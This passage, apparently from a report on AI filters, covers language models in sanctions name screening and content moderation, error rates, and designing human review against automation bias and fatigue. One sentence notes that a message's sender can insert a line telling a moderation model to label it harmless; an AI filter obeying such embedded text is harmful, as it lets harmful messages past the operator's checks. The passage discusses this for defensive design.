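The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial firms, has tested many such systems. Its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of alerts identified the right sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75 percent did when the spelling differed slightly. These percentages cover only the alerts raised, so they don't show how many names raised no alert. Some of the faults were mundane: honorifics lowered scores below the threshold, some systems skipped one-word names and names containing digits, and some names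 too long for the system failed without an alert.

Lists also go out of date. About two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive work applied list updates within a day. One bank received a returned payment just after the original sender was sanctioned. The bank didn't check the payment against the new list, so it gave the money back to the sender when it should have frozen it.

### The Federal Reserve study

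Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve Board but do not speak for it, tested whether language models could do better than fuzzy matching. Each model compared 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists with four strings each: an identical copy, a plausible variant, a similar string with a different meaning, and an unrelated one, for a total of 2,756 comparisons. GPT-4o, which was not among the models tested, helped write the variants and lookalikes in batches small enough for the researchers to check.

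Eight models, a large and a small one from each of four developers, rated every pair from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results at matching thresholds between 80 and 95. The best fuzzy method was a weighted ratio, which calculates several similarity measures and returns the highest after some adjustments. Compared with this method on normalised text, the large models made 92 percent fewer false positives and detected 11 percent more matches. The small models detected just as many and made 80 percent fewer false positives. Most of the language models' scores were close to 0 or 100, so changing the threshold made little difference. Raising it made the fuzzy methods miss many more matches.

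Much of the models' advantage in finding matches came from abbreviations. On the raw text, they detected 40 percent more matches on average than the fuzzy methods. After the researchers wrote 54 replacements, such as "limited" for "ltd", that gap shrank to about 17 percent, but the gap in false positives hardly changed. An operator who mainly wants to catch more variants should therefore improve the rules first. The stronger reason to use a language model is to reduce false alarms.

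Those gains took a lot of computing time. The fuzzy methods finished 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds, and the large models needed three minutes on average, over 10,000 times as long. Allen and Hatfield therefore designed a cascade:

1. If the two strings are identical, return a score of 100.
2. Otherwise, calculate the weighted ratio. Return 0 if it is below 45 and 100 if it is above 98.
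3. Send only the pairs in between to a language model.

Both Mellat comparisons would go to the language model. The cascade cut the large models' average running time by 45 percent, from 180 seconds to 99, with no loss of accuracy. With the fastest large model, the cascade took 49 seconds.

The saving depends on the mix of cases. Half the pairs in the main test were either identical or unrelated, and rules can settle most of them. A bank compares each payment with thousands of entries that are nearly all unrelated, so rules could settle a much larger share. True matches are also far rarer in practice than in the test, where they made up half the pairs. The FCA reports that 95 percent of the firms with automated or repeat screening had found no true match among their clients since 2022.

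The bounds work like the human review band, but with a language model as the reviewer. Allen and Hatfield chose them by looking at results on the same data, so the cascade may make more mistakes on a new set of names. They also didn't weigh the harm from each kind of error. The lower bound needs the most care, because if a sanctioned company scores 44, the cascade clears it without consulting the model.

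The study also left out the hardest names. It covered organisations but no individuals, partly because the US lists contain so many phonetic spellings of people's names. The ten countries were all Western, with languages the researchers felt able to check, whereas the most common original languages on the US lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The researchers compared pairs of strings rather than searching a full list. The variants GPT-4o generated may also differ from the names a sanctioned company would choose.

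### Personal names and other scripts

Smith and colleagues tested language models on real records, including records of people and names in several scripts. Their dataset has 755,540 pairs of records. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists into one database, judged about two-thirds of the pairs directly. Smith and colleagues compared the models with OpenSanctions' matcher, which adds up 18 features, such as name similarity and matching dates, using weights fitted to data.

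The matcher wrongly matched about 62 percent of the pairs of records that described different people, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o. These were hard cases, since an earlier step had removed the obvious non-matches. The matcher did slightly better than GPT-4o on true matches, missing 0.6 percent compared with 0.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, missed 8 percent. The language models' errors came mostly from names in different scripts and from treating small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart, as proof that the records described different people.

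*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 601 pairs of names that belonged to the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5 percent of them in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Pseudonyms are harder to match than spelling variants and the model is small and old, so a current screening system should do better. Most of the loss came from a badly placed threshold, since adding one constant to the model's scores raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs from 53 to 88 percent. An operator that screens several scripts should therefore check the threshold for each one.

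Huyut's test is closer to a bank's daily work. It used 12,200 invented customers, of whom 1,200 were people on the UK or EU lists. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found everyone whose name matched exactly and 99 percent of those whose names had typing errors. It found only 69 percent of people with Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a model that compares names by learned similarity raised this to 74 percent. These missed matches were the largest losses in the system, because nobody looks at a customer who never raises an alert.

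Three language models then decided which alerts to clear under a written policy. Huyut compared them with a rule that cleared a customer only if the date of birth conflicted with every date on the list. The rule sent 298 innocent customers to an investigator, while the models sent between 7 and 206. After Huyut excluded 21 customers with faulty dates in the test data, the rule missed no listed people and the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent. Huyut had found the faulty dates because the rule missed some listed people, which should have been impossible. With those customers included, the models had seemed about as safe as the rule.

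Gemma-4-31b sent only 7 innocent customers to an investigator, but it missed 17 people on a sanctions list. It saved 291 investigations compared with the rule, or about 17 for each miss, which is too few to justify a sanctions breach at almost any cost per breach. But about a tenth of the customers in the test were on a sanctions list. If listed customers were a thousand times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, the model would save about 17,000 investigations for each miss, and the decision would be harder for a bank.

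Huyut suggests having a rule compare the dates and the model judge only the names, but did not test this. It would remove the mistakes that models make with dates, but not Gemma's most common mistake, treating variants of a name as different names, which caused 11 of its 17 misses.

### What the authorities say about AI

UK guidance from 2026 barely covers AI specifically. The FCA's report mentions it only to note that some firms are exploring it to find anomalies in trade documents. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) warns that "automation is not a safety net" and tells firms to ask whether their screening can handle spelling variants. This advice applies to a language model as much as to a fuzzy matcher. The FCA also found that some firms needed their software vendor to explain why certain names raised no alert. Those firms would probably find a language model even harder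 to explain.

The EU is more specific. Huyut cites an anti-money-laundering regulation, applicable from July 2027, that lets banks use AI in decisions such as whether to accept or refuse a customer only with "meaningful human intervention". Customers will also have the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. Huyut notes that if clearing an alert counts as such a decision, people will need to check a sample of the alerts the model clears. Reviewing only the alerts it passes on would miss those it wrongly cleared, which are its most dangerous errors.

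### A test for using rules alone

Rules are enough if the operator can list or exactly describe what is forbidden. One way to check is to have two people apply the written condition to a few hundred past messages. If they agree on which messages meet it without interpreting it, and those are the messages the operator wants to stop, a computer can apply the rule on its own. A rule that blocks a known file passes this test, and so does a limit on messages per minute. Someone still has to keep the list or limit up to date.

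Fixed rules are only partly enough for sanctioned names, because a name in a payment may be spelled differently from the one on the list. A loose rule can find possible matches for a person or a model to judge. Fixed rules are not enough for threats, because two people can read the same words and disagree about whether the sender was joking.

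## When an AI filter can decide alone

Nobody can list every way of making a threat, so an AI filter has to work from examples or a written policy, and it will get some messages wrong. The operator needs to find the cases where those mistakes are rare and minor enough that no person has to review the filter's decisions.

### From a message to a score

A classifier turns the text into numbers and combines them into a score. In the simplest kind, training gives every word a weight. The classifier adds the weights of a message's words to a fixed starting value, then converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the starting value is −3 and the weights are 4 for "kill", 0.5 for "you", −3 for "process" and 0 for everything else. "I'll kill you" has a total of 1.5 and scores 0.82. A programmer's "I'll kill the process" has a total of −2 and scores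 0.12.

A word-counting classifier gives "kill" the same weight in every sentence. Later classifiers use neural networks such as Google's BERT, which learned to fill in missing words and represents a word differently depending on its neighbours. In *Classifying an Incoming Customer Message into Spam Versus Ham*, Astvansh compared the two kinds on messages to an American shoe retailer. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of legitimate messages let through, was 87 percent for both the best word-counting classifier and one based on BERT. It was 91 percent for RoBERTa and 92 percent for XLNet, two newer networks.

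A classifier is fast and gives the same message the same score every time, but it has learned only one policy. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a change in the rules can mean labelling new examples and retraining.

### A policy in the prompt

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model returns a label, its reasoning and a probability. The prompt can also include the sender's profile, stated country and recent posts, which can help the model interpret ambiguous messages. For example, someone who posts about software all day and mentions killing something probably means a computer process.

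Language models also make it easier to cover many languages. Meta says its newer systems handle languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Quality still varies by language. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), hate speech detectors based on Claude and Llama both had lower precision in Greek than in English or French.

Changing the policy takes longer than editing the prompt, because somebody still has to draft and test the new wording (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*).

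An AI filter's decisions are hard to keep stable. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the decision on the same message. The length of the prompt and the position of the relevant information also affect decisions. An operator who rents a model doesn't control the whole prompt, because the developer's instructions take priority. The message is also part of the prompt, so its sender can add a line telling the model to label it harmless.

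Written policies also have gaps. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) looks at slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. If the policy doesn't mention reclaimed slurs, the outcome depends on the model, and models differ widely. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged about 10 percent with the same instructions.

Past decisions can fill some of these gaps. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya, two models that accept a written policy but return only a choice, a score or a probability. For each message, they retrieved the five most similar earlier cases and added them to the input. The cases generally helped Jev choose the right rule and separate harmful posts from harmless ones. With Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at separating harmful posts from harmless ones.

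A reviewer can check the model's reasoning, but Huyut's sanctions test showed that a decision can contradict the reasoning behind it. The model's confidence is also hard to use. For every general-purpose model that Hu tested, the confidence it stated on a scale of 1 to 10 matched its accuracy better than the probability calculated from its output. But when a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful block, an operator needs a threshold near 0.01, and a ten-point scale is far too coarse for that.

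### One day on Twitter

Most tests of AI filters use collections in which harmful messages are common. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, instead used tweets from an ordinary day. They started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from 24 hours in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. They then sampled 540,000 original tweets across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three native speakers labelled each one according to Twitter's own policy, under which insults counted as hate only if they attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality.

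On average across the eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful and 0.025 percent were violently hateful. That is about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in total. Someone who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. The data don't show whether Twitter or the tweets' authors deleted the rest, so Twitter may have removed fewer than 20 percent. After adjusting for other differences, hateful tweets disappeared only about 3 percentage points more often than non-hateful ones, a gap that could be due to chance. In a smaller sample, the gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but the previous moderation team had about a month to act before the takeover changed it.

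These figures show what Twitter did, but its filters may have been capable of more. Tonneau and colleagues therefore tested up to five popular open-source classifiers per language, the widely used commercial classifier Perspective API, and GPT-5.1. No classifier had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Perspective performed best in all eight languages. Its average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French.

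Rude tweets that attacked no protected group caused much of the trouble. They made up 38 percent of the tweets with the top 0.5 percent of scores. The classifiers also flagged tweets in which people quoted hate speech to discuss it.

GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only at very low precision, but this result is weaker evidence against language models than it looks. The researchers tried only one prompt, which defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group". The annotators defined hate more narrowly, as a direct attack or incitement to violence, so the prompt may have caused some of the false positives. GPT-5.1 also had to answer 1 or 0 instead of giving a score, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust.

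Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.1, but there appear to be no published results for them on representative data. On Hu's test items, about half of them harmful, the small model gpt-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of harmless items and missed 19.4 percent of harmful ones, so about 89 percent of the items it flagged were harmful. With the same error rates and Twitter's base rate, only 2.4 percent of the tweets it flagged would be hateful. The real figure would probably be higher, because some of Hu's harmless items were chosen to look dangerous, unlike most tweets. Still, a filter that caught 80 percent of hateful tweets could wrongly flag only about one legitimate tweet in 1,700 if 80 percent of its removals were to be correct.

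### Ranking tweets for reviewers

The same classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 percent of scores. At a base rate of 0.29 percent, this group would contain about 21 legitimate tweets for every hateful one, so if a filter removed the whole group, about 95 percent of its removals would be mistakes. But a reviewer reading the group would find hateful tweets nearly 16 times as often as in a random sample.

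Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which people review the highest-ranked tweets until their working hours run out. The ranking combined the hate score with likes, replies and other interactions in a tweet's first ten minutes, so that reviewers saw popular tweets first. Each reviewer judged 100 tweets an hour, and three reviewers judged each tweet. The study mainly measured the share of interactions with hateful tweets that the system would prevent, using interactions as a proxy for exposure.

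In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) reported its moderator numbers for six of the languages. The simulation assumed that 31 percent of those moderators worked on hate speech, in line with its share of manual decisions. These hate speech moderators would have prevented 24.5 percent of exposure on average, with meaningful reductions in English, French and German and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows what it would take to prevent 80 percent, with costs given as shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

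| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, English only | Cost, all eight languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 8.2% | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 2.7% | 5.5% |

Preventing exposure is cheaper than finding every hateful tweet because two-thirds of hateful tweets had no interactions in the first ten minutes, while 11 percent received 80 percent of the interactions. For German-language tweets, preventing 80 percent of exposure would cost about $21 million a year with three reviewers per tweet. The German law then in force allowed fines of up to €50 million, and the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover.

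Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than because of technical limits. Their figures support this for English and German, but less well for Arabic and Turkish. Detection was poor in those two languages, which account for much of the cost across all eight.

The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see and act before anyone else sees it. If they missed 10 percent, an 80 percent reduction in exposure would become 72 percent. The results don't count wrongful removals. If reviewers misjudged 5 percent of the legitimate tweets in the top 3.2 percent, they would remove about as many legitimate tweets as hateful ones. A majority vote among three reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent, but the study's annotators agreed only moderately, so several reviewers would probably misjudge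 some of the same tweets.

The simulation also has a timing problem. It ranks tweets partly by their interactions in the first ten minutes, then counts those same interactions as exposure prevented, even though they have already happened by the time it ranks the tweets. The result holds only if early interactions are a good guide to later ones.

### The case for acting without review

The study's figures imply about 98 million original tweets a day in the eight languages. At 800 tweets per reviewer per day, reading each one once would take more than 120,000 people. The filter therefore has to make some decisions alone. Even in the triage system, it decides alone about every tweet that no reviewer reaches, and half of the hateful tweets are outside the top 3.2 percent.

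Automatic removal also works before a post has spread, and it spares reviewers from seeing the worst material. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* gives an accuracy of 99.2 percent in removing content that breaks its rules, across more than 27 million removals in the first half of 2025. If this means that 99.2 percent of removals were correct, over 200,000 were wrong. The figure predates the rise to 104 million removals, so it may not describe the system that made those later removals.

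TikTok's error rate appears higher in its worldwide figures. In the last quarter of 2025, it removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them through automation, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstatements equal 4.8 percent of removals, but they cover a different region and period from the 99.2 percent figure, and some may concern videos removed earlier. The true error rate could be higher still, because reinstatements would not include wrongly removed videos that nobody asked TikTok to check again.

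### What Meta would have to publish

In January 2025, Meta said that scanning automatically for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. But in July 2026, Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's new AI tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10 percent more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). He also said that five disputed account bans in the news came from older tools. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes the same percentages to tests since March, and cites an insider who says the models still remove harmless content.

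If both percentages come from the same test and "mistakes" means wrongful removals, this is real progress. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so a tool that reduces both must be better at telling violations from legitimate posts. To show that it is, Meta would need to publish:

- the number of posts in the test and how it selected them, since posts from a review queue are a poor guide to performance on all posts,
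- wrongful removals and misses as separate counts, for staff and AI on the same posts,
- who decided the correct answers, and whether they knew which decisions came from the AI,
- results by language and type of violation, with the share of cases the AI passed to a person.

An AI filter's test results depend partly on where the correct answers come from. Meta compares its AI with its most experienced reviewers, and the models learned from reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers consistently make the same mistake, the AI may have learned it too, and the test would count it as correct.

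Meta would also have to report how many decisions the AI makes. If automation led Meta to make 15 percent more decisions, a 13 percent lower error rate would leave the number of mistakes unchanged. Such counts can be published. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* cites at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. A 13 percent cut in the combined total would leave about 46 million a quarter.

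On its page about AI enforcement, Meta reports that in early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The page doesn't include how many cases were tested or how many legitimate messages the scam filter stopped. Meta also reports that AI cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80 percent, but a filter that removed every account resembling a celebrity's, including fan pages, could achieve the same reduction.

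### Conditions for deciding alone

The bounds of the review band also limit how often an automatic decision may be wrong. Assuming a perfect reviewer and the earlier costs of 2 for a review, 50 for a wrongful block and 5,000 for a miss, automatically blocking a group of messages with similar scores is justified only if fewer than 4 percent of them are harmless. Automatically delivering such a group is justified only if fewer than 0.04 percent are harmful. These limits would be looser if reviewers made mistakes.

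The operator has to measure these shares on the service's real messages. Astvansh trained the retailer's classifiers on a sample that was 30 percent spam, although spam made up only 3.93 percent of all messages. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 5.31 percent of legitimate messages, and its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 87 percent of the spam. With those error rates, 88 percent of its flags would be correct if 30 percent of messages were spam, but only about 40 percent would be correct at the actual rate of 3.93 percent. The retailer had said that its main concern was to avoid ignoring genuine customers.

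Checking automatic blocks takes little labelling. If 74 randomly chosen blocks all turn out to be correct, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 4 percent of blocks are wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 0.04 percent of delivered messages are harmful takes a random sample of about 7,500 with no harmful messages in it. Measuring recall may take even more labelling, because a random sample can contain very few harmful messages. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 random Portuguese tweets and found only 32 hateful ones.

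The tolerable error rate depends on how well mistakes can be remedied. If senders can get a wrongful block reversed within minutes, its cost might fall from 50 to 5, and up to 40 percent of automatic blocks could be wrong before a review became worthwhile. If the block destroys a business and the cost is 500, the limit is 0.4 percent. The same filter might therefore be good enough to put a warning label on a post but not to delete the author's account. Remedies also matter for harmful messages that the filter misses. Meta uses language models to clear posts from its review queues when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER, and users can still report such a post later. A bank, however, may be unable to recover a payment once it has gone out.

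A test result applies only to messages like those tested, judged by the same model with the same prompt. Senders change their wording to get past the filter, and a supplier may replace the model. Before changing the model or the prompt, the operator should run both versions on the same messages and examine every decision that differs. If rewording the prompt changes 1 percent of decisions, 10,000 in every million messages get a different result. If 0.1 percent of messages are harmful, only 1,000 of that million are, so at least 9,000 of the changes affect legitimate messages.

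Finally, somebody must be able to stop the filter quickly. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which 0.1 percent are harmful, and a faulty update raises the share of legitimate messages its filter blocks from 0.1 to 2 percent. The filter then wrongly blocks about 790 more messages every hour. If an engineer stops it after an hour, the damage is small, but over a 60-hour weekend it would reach about 47,000 messages. The operator could notice this fault by counting blocked messages, because the total would rise about tenfold. A filter that stops catching harmful messages altogether is harder to notice, because the total falls only by about half. To detect that, the operator can regularly send known harmful messages through the filter.

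The operator also has to decide in advance what happens to messages while the filter is off. A social network could go back to the previous version of the filter or deliver posts and check them later. If a crisis service switches off the filter that alerts its counsellors, people have to read the incoming messages until the filter is working again.

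## Making human review catch mistakes

People can check a filter's decisions or take over from it, but they make mistakes too. Some common ways of organising review make those mistakes more likely.

### Where a person can step in

A person who reviews a message before a block takes effect can prevent a wrongful block. The message has to wait, so this suits a payment that can be held for an hour better than a chatbot reply due in two seconds. The reviewer also sees only what the filter flags. In the opening example of a million messages with a base rate of 0.1 percent, the reviewer can't catch the 50 harmful messages that the filter misses.

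Human review soon after the filter acts can shorten a wrongful block but not prevent it. A three-hour delay does little harm to someone sharing a holiday photo, but a supplier paid three hours late may lose a contract. If the filter wrongly let a message through, later review can stop more people from seeing a harmful post but may not recover a payment.

Reviewing a sample of finished decisions helps few individual senders, but it can reveal a fault that affects thousands of messages. The sample can also include messages that the filter delivered, although misses are hard to find this way. In the example, a reviewer who read 1,000 random delivered messages a day would find about one miss every 20 days.

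*Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes an EU expert group's three terms for human oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, one "on the loop" monitors the running system, and one "in command" decides whether, when and how to use it.

### Disagreement, rare targets and fatigue

Trained reviewers often disagree. During a political crisis in Pakistan in 2023, Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a politician's speech 45 times. Vargas Penagos reports that two reviewers then reached opposite decisions about whether it broke the rules, and Meta's policy experts had to settle the matter.

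Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.52 for annotators who applied Facebook's rules to Arabic posts, compared with 0.37 when they went by personal opinion. Written rules seem to help, but the outcome still depends partly on who reviews the message.

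Reviewers also miss a larger share of harmful items when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students tried to pick out cancerous white blood cells in photographs. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies errors that most voters make. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 study that found it in newly trained airport screeners.

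A review queue can easily have this problem. In the example, only 950 (8.7 percent) of the 10,940 flagged messages are harmful. Reviewers who missed 51.1 percent of them would release 485 harmful messages that the filter had correctly stopped. Professional reviewers reading messages may do much better than students looking at cells, but the operator should test this before letting them release anything.

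Fatigue adds to reviewers' errors. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) compares moderation to assembly-line work, whose short, repeated tasks cause boredom. Heavy workloads also impair moderators' attention and judgement, according to *Power Echoes* (2026), so they may focus on one kind of harmful content and become less alert to others.

### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured it in a trial of a Microsoft tool that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono, who works at Microsoft, gave 167 security analysts 25 emails each. One group saw the tool's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not. The tool had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible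 reasons.

When the tool appeared to clear a malicious email, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 percent of the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these figures represent about 26 mistakes among 56 people and 9 among 52. Seeing a "malicious" verdict made no clear difference, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The analysts checked the tool's alarms properly but were less careful when it found nothing.

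Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't look at cleared emails, because they mostly agree with the tool. But the control group, which didn't see the tool's verdicts, caught 83 percent of the wrongly cleared emails, so an operator could instead hide the verdict. That would cause more false alarms. The control group called 35 percent of correctly cleared emails malicious, compared with 14 percent for the group that saw the verdicts. With the earlier costs of 50 for a wrongful block and 5,000 for a miss, hiding the verdict is better if more than about 0.7 percent of the cleared emails are malicious.

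Wrong advice can do even more damage. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found this bias used online workers with little reason to check the answers. That difference can't explain the phishing result, because Bono's analysts were professionals who earned more for accurate work.

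The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. If reviewers can agree with one click but must write an explanation to disagree, they will probably agree too often.

### Whether people improve on the AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was more capable, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was more capable.

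In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They covered 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. An operator running a pilot should therefore measure the filter alone, as well as reviewers with and without it.

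If the filter is already more accurate than the reviewers, showing them the filter's answer and asking them to judge the same text may well make decisions worse. Giving them a different task, such as phoning the customer, looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although this correlation across studies may have other causes.

People aren't always more cautious than AI. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13 to 14 percent of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none.

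### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies. Most of them require people to notice and correct the algorithm's mistakes, which Green argues people cannot do. He thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm.

Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of a bad tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may take the blame for the tool's mistakes. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't help much if nobody knows how to achieve it. Green would instead require the agency to show that the tool is suitable and the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny.

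Some evidence suggests that people can correct algorithms. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistaken recommendations. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions on 24 Reddit forums and found that moderators disputed roughly one case in seven. In 93 percent of the disputes where a bot acted first and a person last, the person restored something the bot had removed.

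A well-designed AI assistant can also help reviewers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases. Students with an AI assistant that quoted the evidence for each recommendation were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it.

These findings show that oversight can work under some conditions, but Green's demand for evidence still applies. The Reddit logs don't show how many wrongful removals nobody noticed, and a student in an experiment has more time than a court clerk. The problem of legitimacy also remains, since a company can justify keeping a poor filter because a person signs off on its decisions. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that the digital-rights group EFF supports, address this by allowing automated removals only when there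 is high confidence in the process, "whether supplemented by human review or not".

### Designing the review

Reviewers should record a judgement before they see the AI's score. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. In simulations on ten datasets, covering topics from skin cancer to fake news, this procedure was more accurate every time than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

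The AI's advice often failed because people ignored it. When the AI was right and a person had first disagreed, the person switched only 34 percent of the time, while a second person who judged independently agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second-person procedure did about 12 points worse than advice, because people and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time.

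In a queue of flagged messages, the AI's judgement is always "harmful", so the procedure is to release a message only if two people independently clear it. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5 percent of legitimate ones, as in the pricing section, one reviewer would release 95 of the 950 harmful messages and leave about 500 legitimate ones blocked. Two reviewers would release about 10 harmful messages and leave 974 legitimate ones blocked.

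At the earlier prices, including 2 for each reading, leaving all 10,940 messages blocked costs about 500,000. Adding one reviewer raises the total to 522,000, while adding two reduces it to 137,000. The real saving would be smaller, because two reviewers often misread the same message. A majority vote would be the wrong way to combine their verdicts when misses are so expensive.

Operators can counter the prevalence effect by planting test messages whose correct answers they already know. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app for labelling medical images. Twenty percent of the real images showed cancerous cells. About a third of all the images were tests, and the app showed people the correct answer after each one. When half the test images were cancerous instead of 20 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

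Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. When 20 percent of the test images were cancerous, the combined yes-or-no answers from nine people missed about 28 percent of the cancerous cells. Combined probabilities, corrected using the test images, missed about 9 percent and raised false alarms on only about 3 percent of healthy cells. Test messages also show how often each reviewer errs, which the operator needs to know to set the review band.

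Reviewers need the authority to overrule the filter and enough information to use it. Someone who sees a payment reference but not the customer's history can only guess whether the filter is right. Quoted evidence, as in the debt cases, lets a reviewer check a recommendation. Managers should not reward reviewers for agreeing with the filter, since that would punish them for catching its mistakes.

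Reviewing harmful content can hurt the people who do it. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators at international contractors and a smaller US group. About 26 percent had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42 and 49 percent had probable depression. Depression was worse where moderators thought their workplace cared little about their wellbeing, so counselling and supportive managers matter as well as limits on daily exposure. Software can also tone down the material. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested this with hateful text and found that it did not reduce accuracy, but the people who used it felt no better and no less tired than a control group.

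### How many reviewers

A reviewer who reads 60 messages an hour for seven hours handles 420 a day. The 10,940 flagged messages therefore need 27 reviewers, since 26 would leave 20 unread. If that many are flagged every day and each reviewer works five days a week, the service needs 38 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness. The table shows how many reviewers other arrangements need each day.

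| Arrangement | Flagged messages per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---:|---:|
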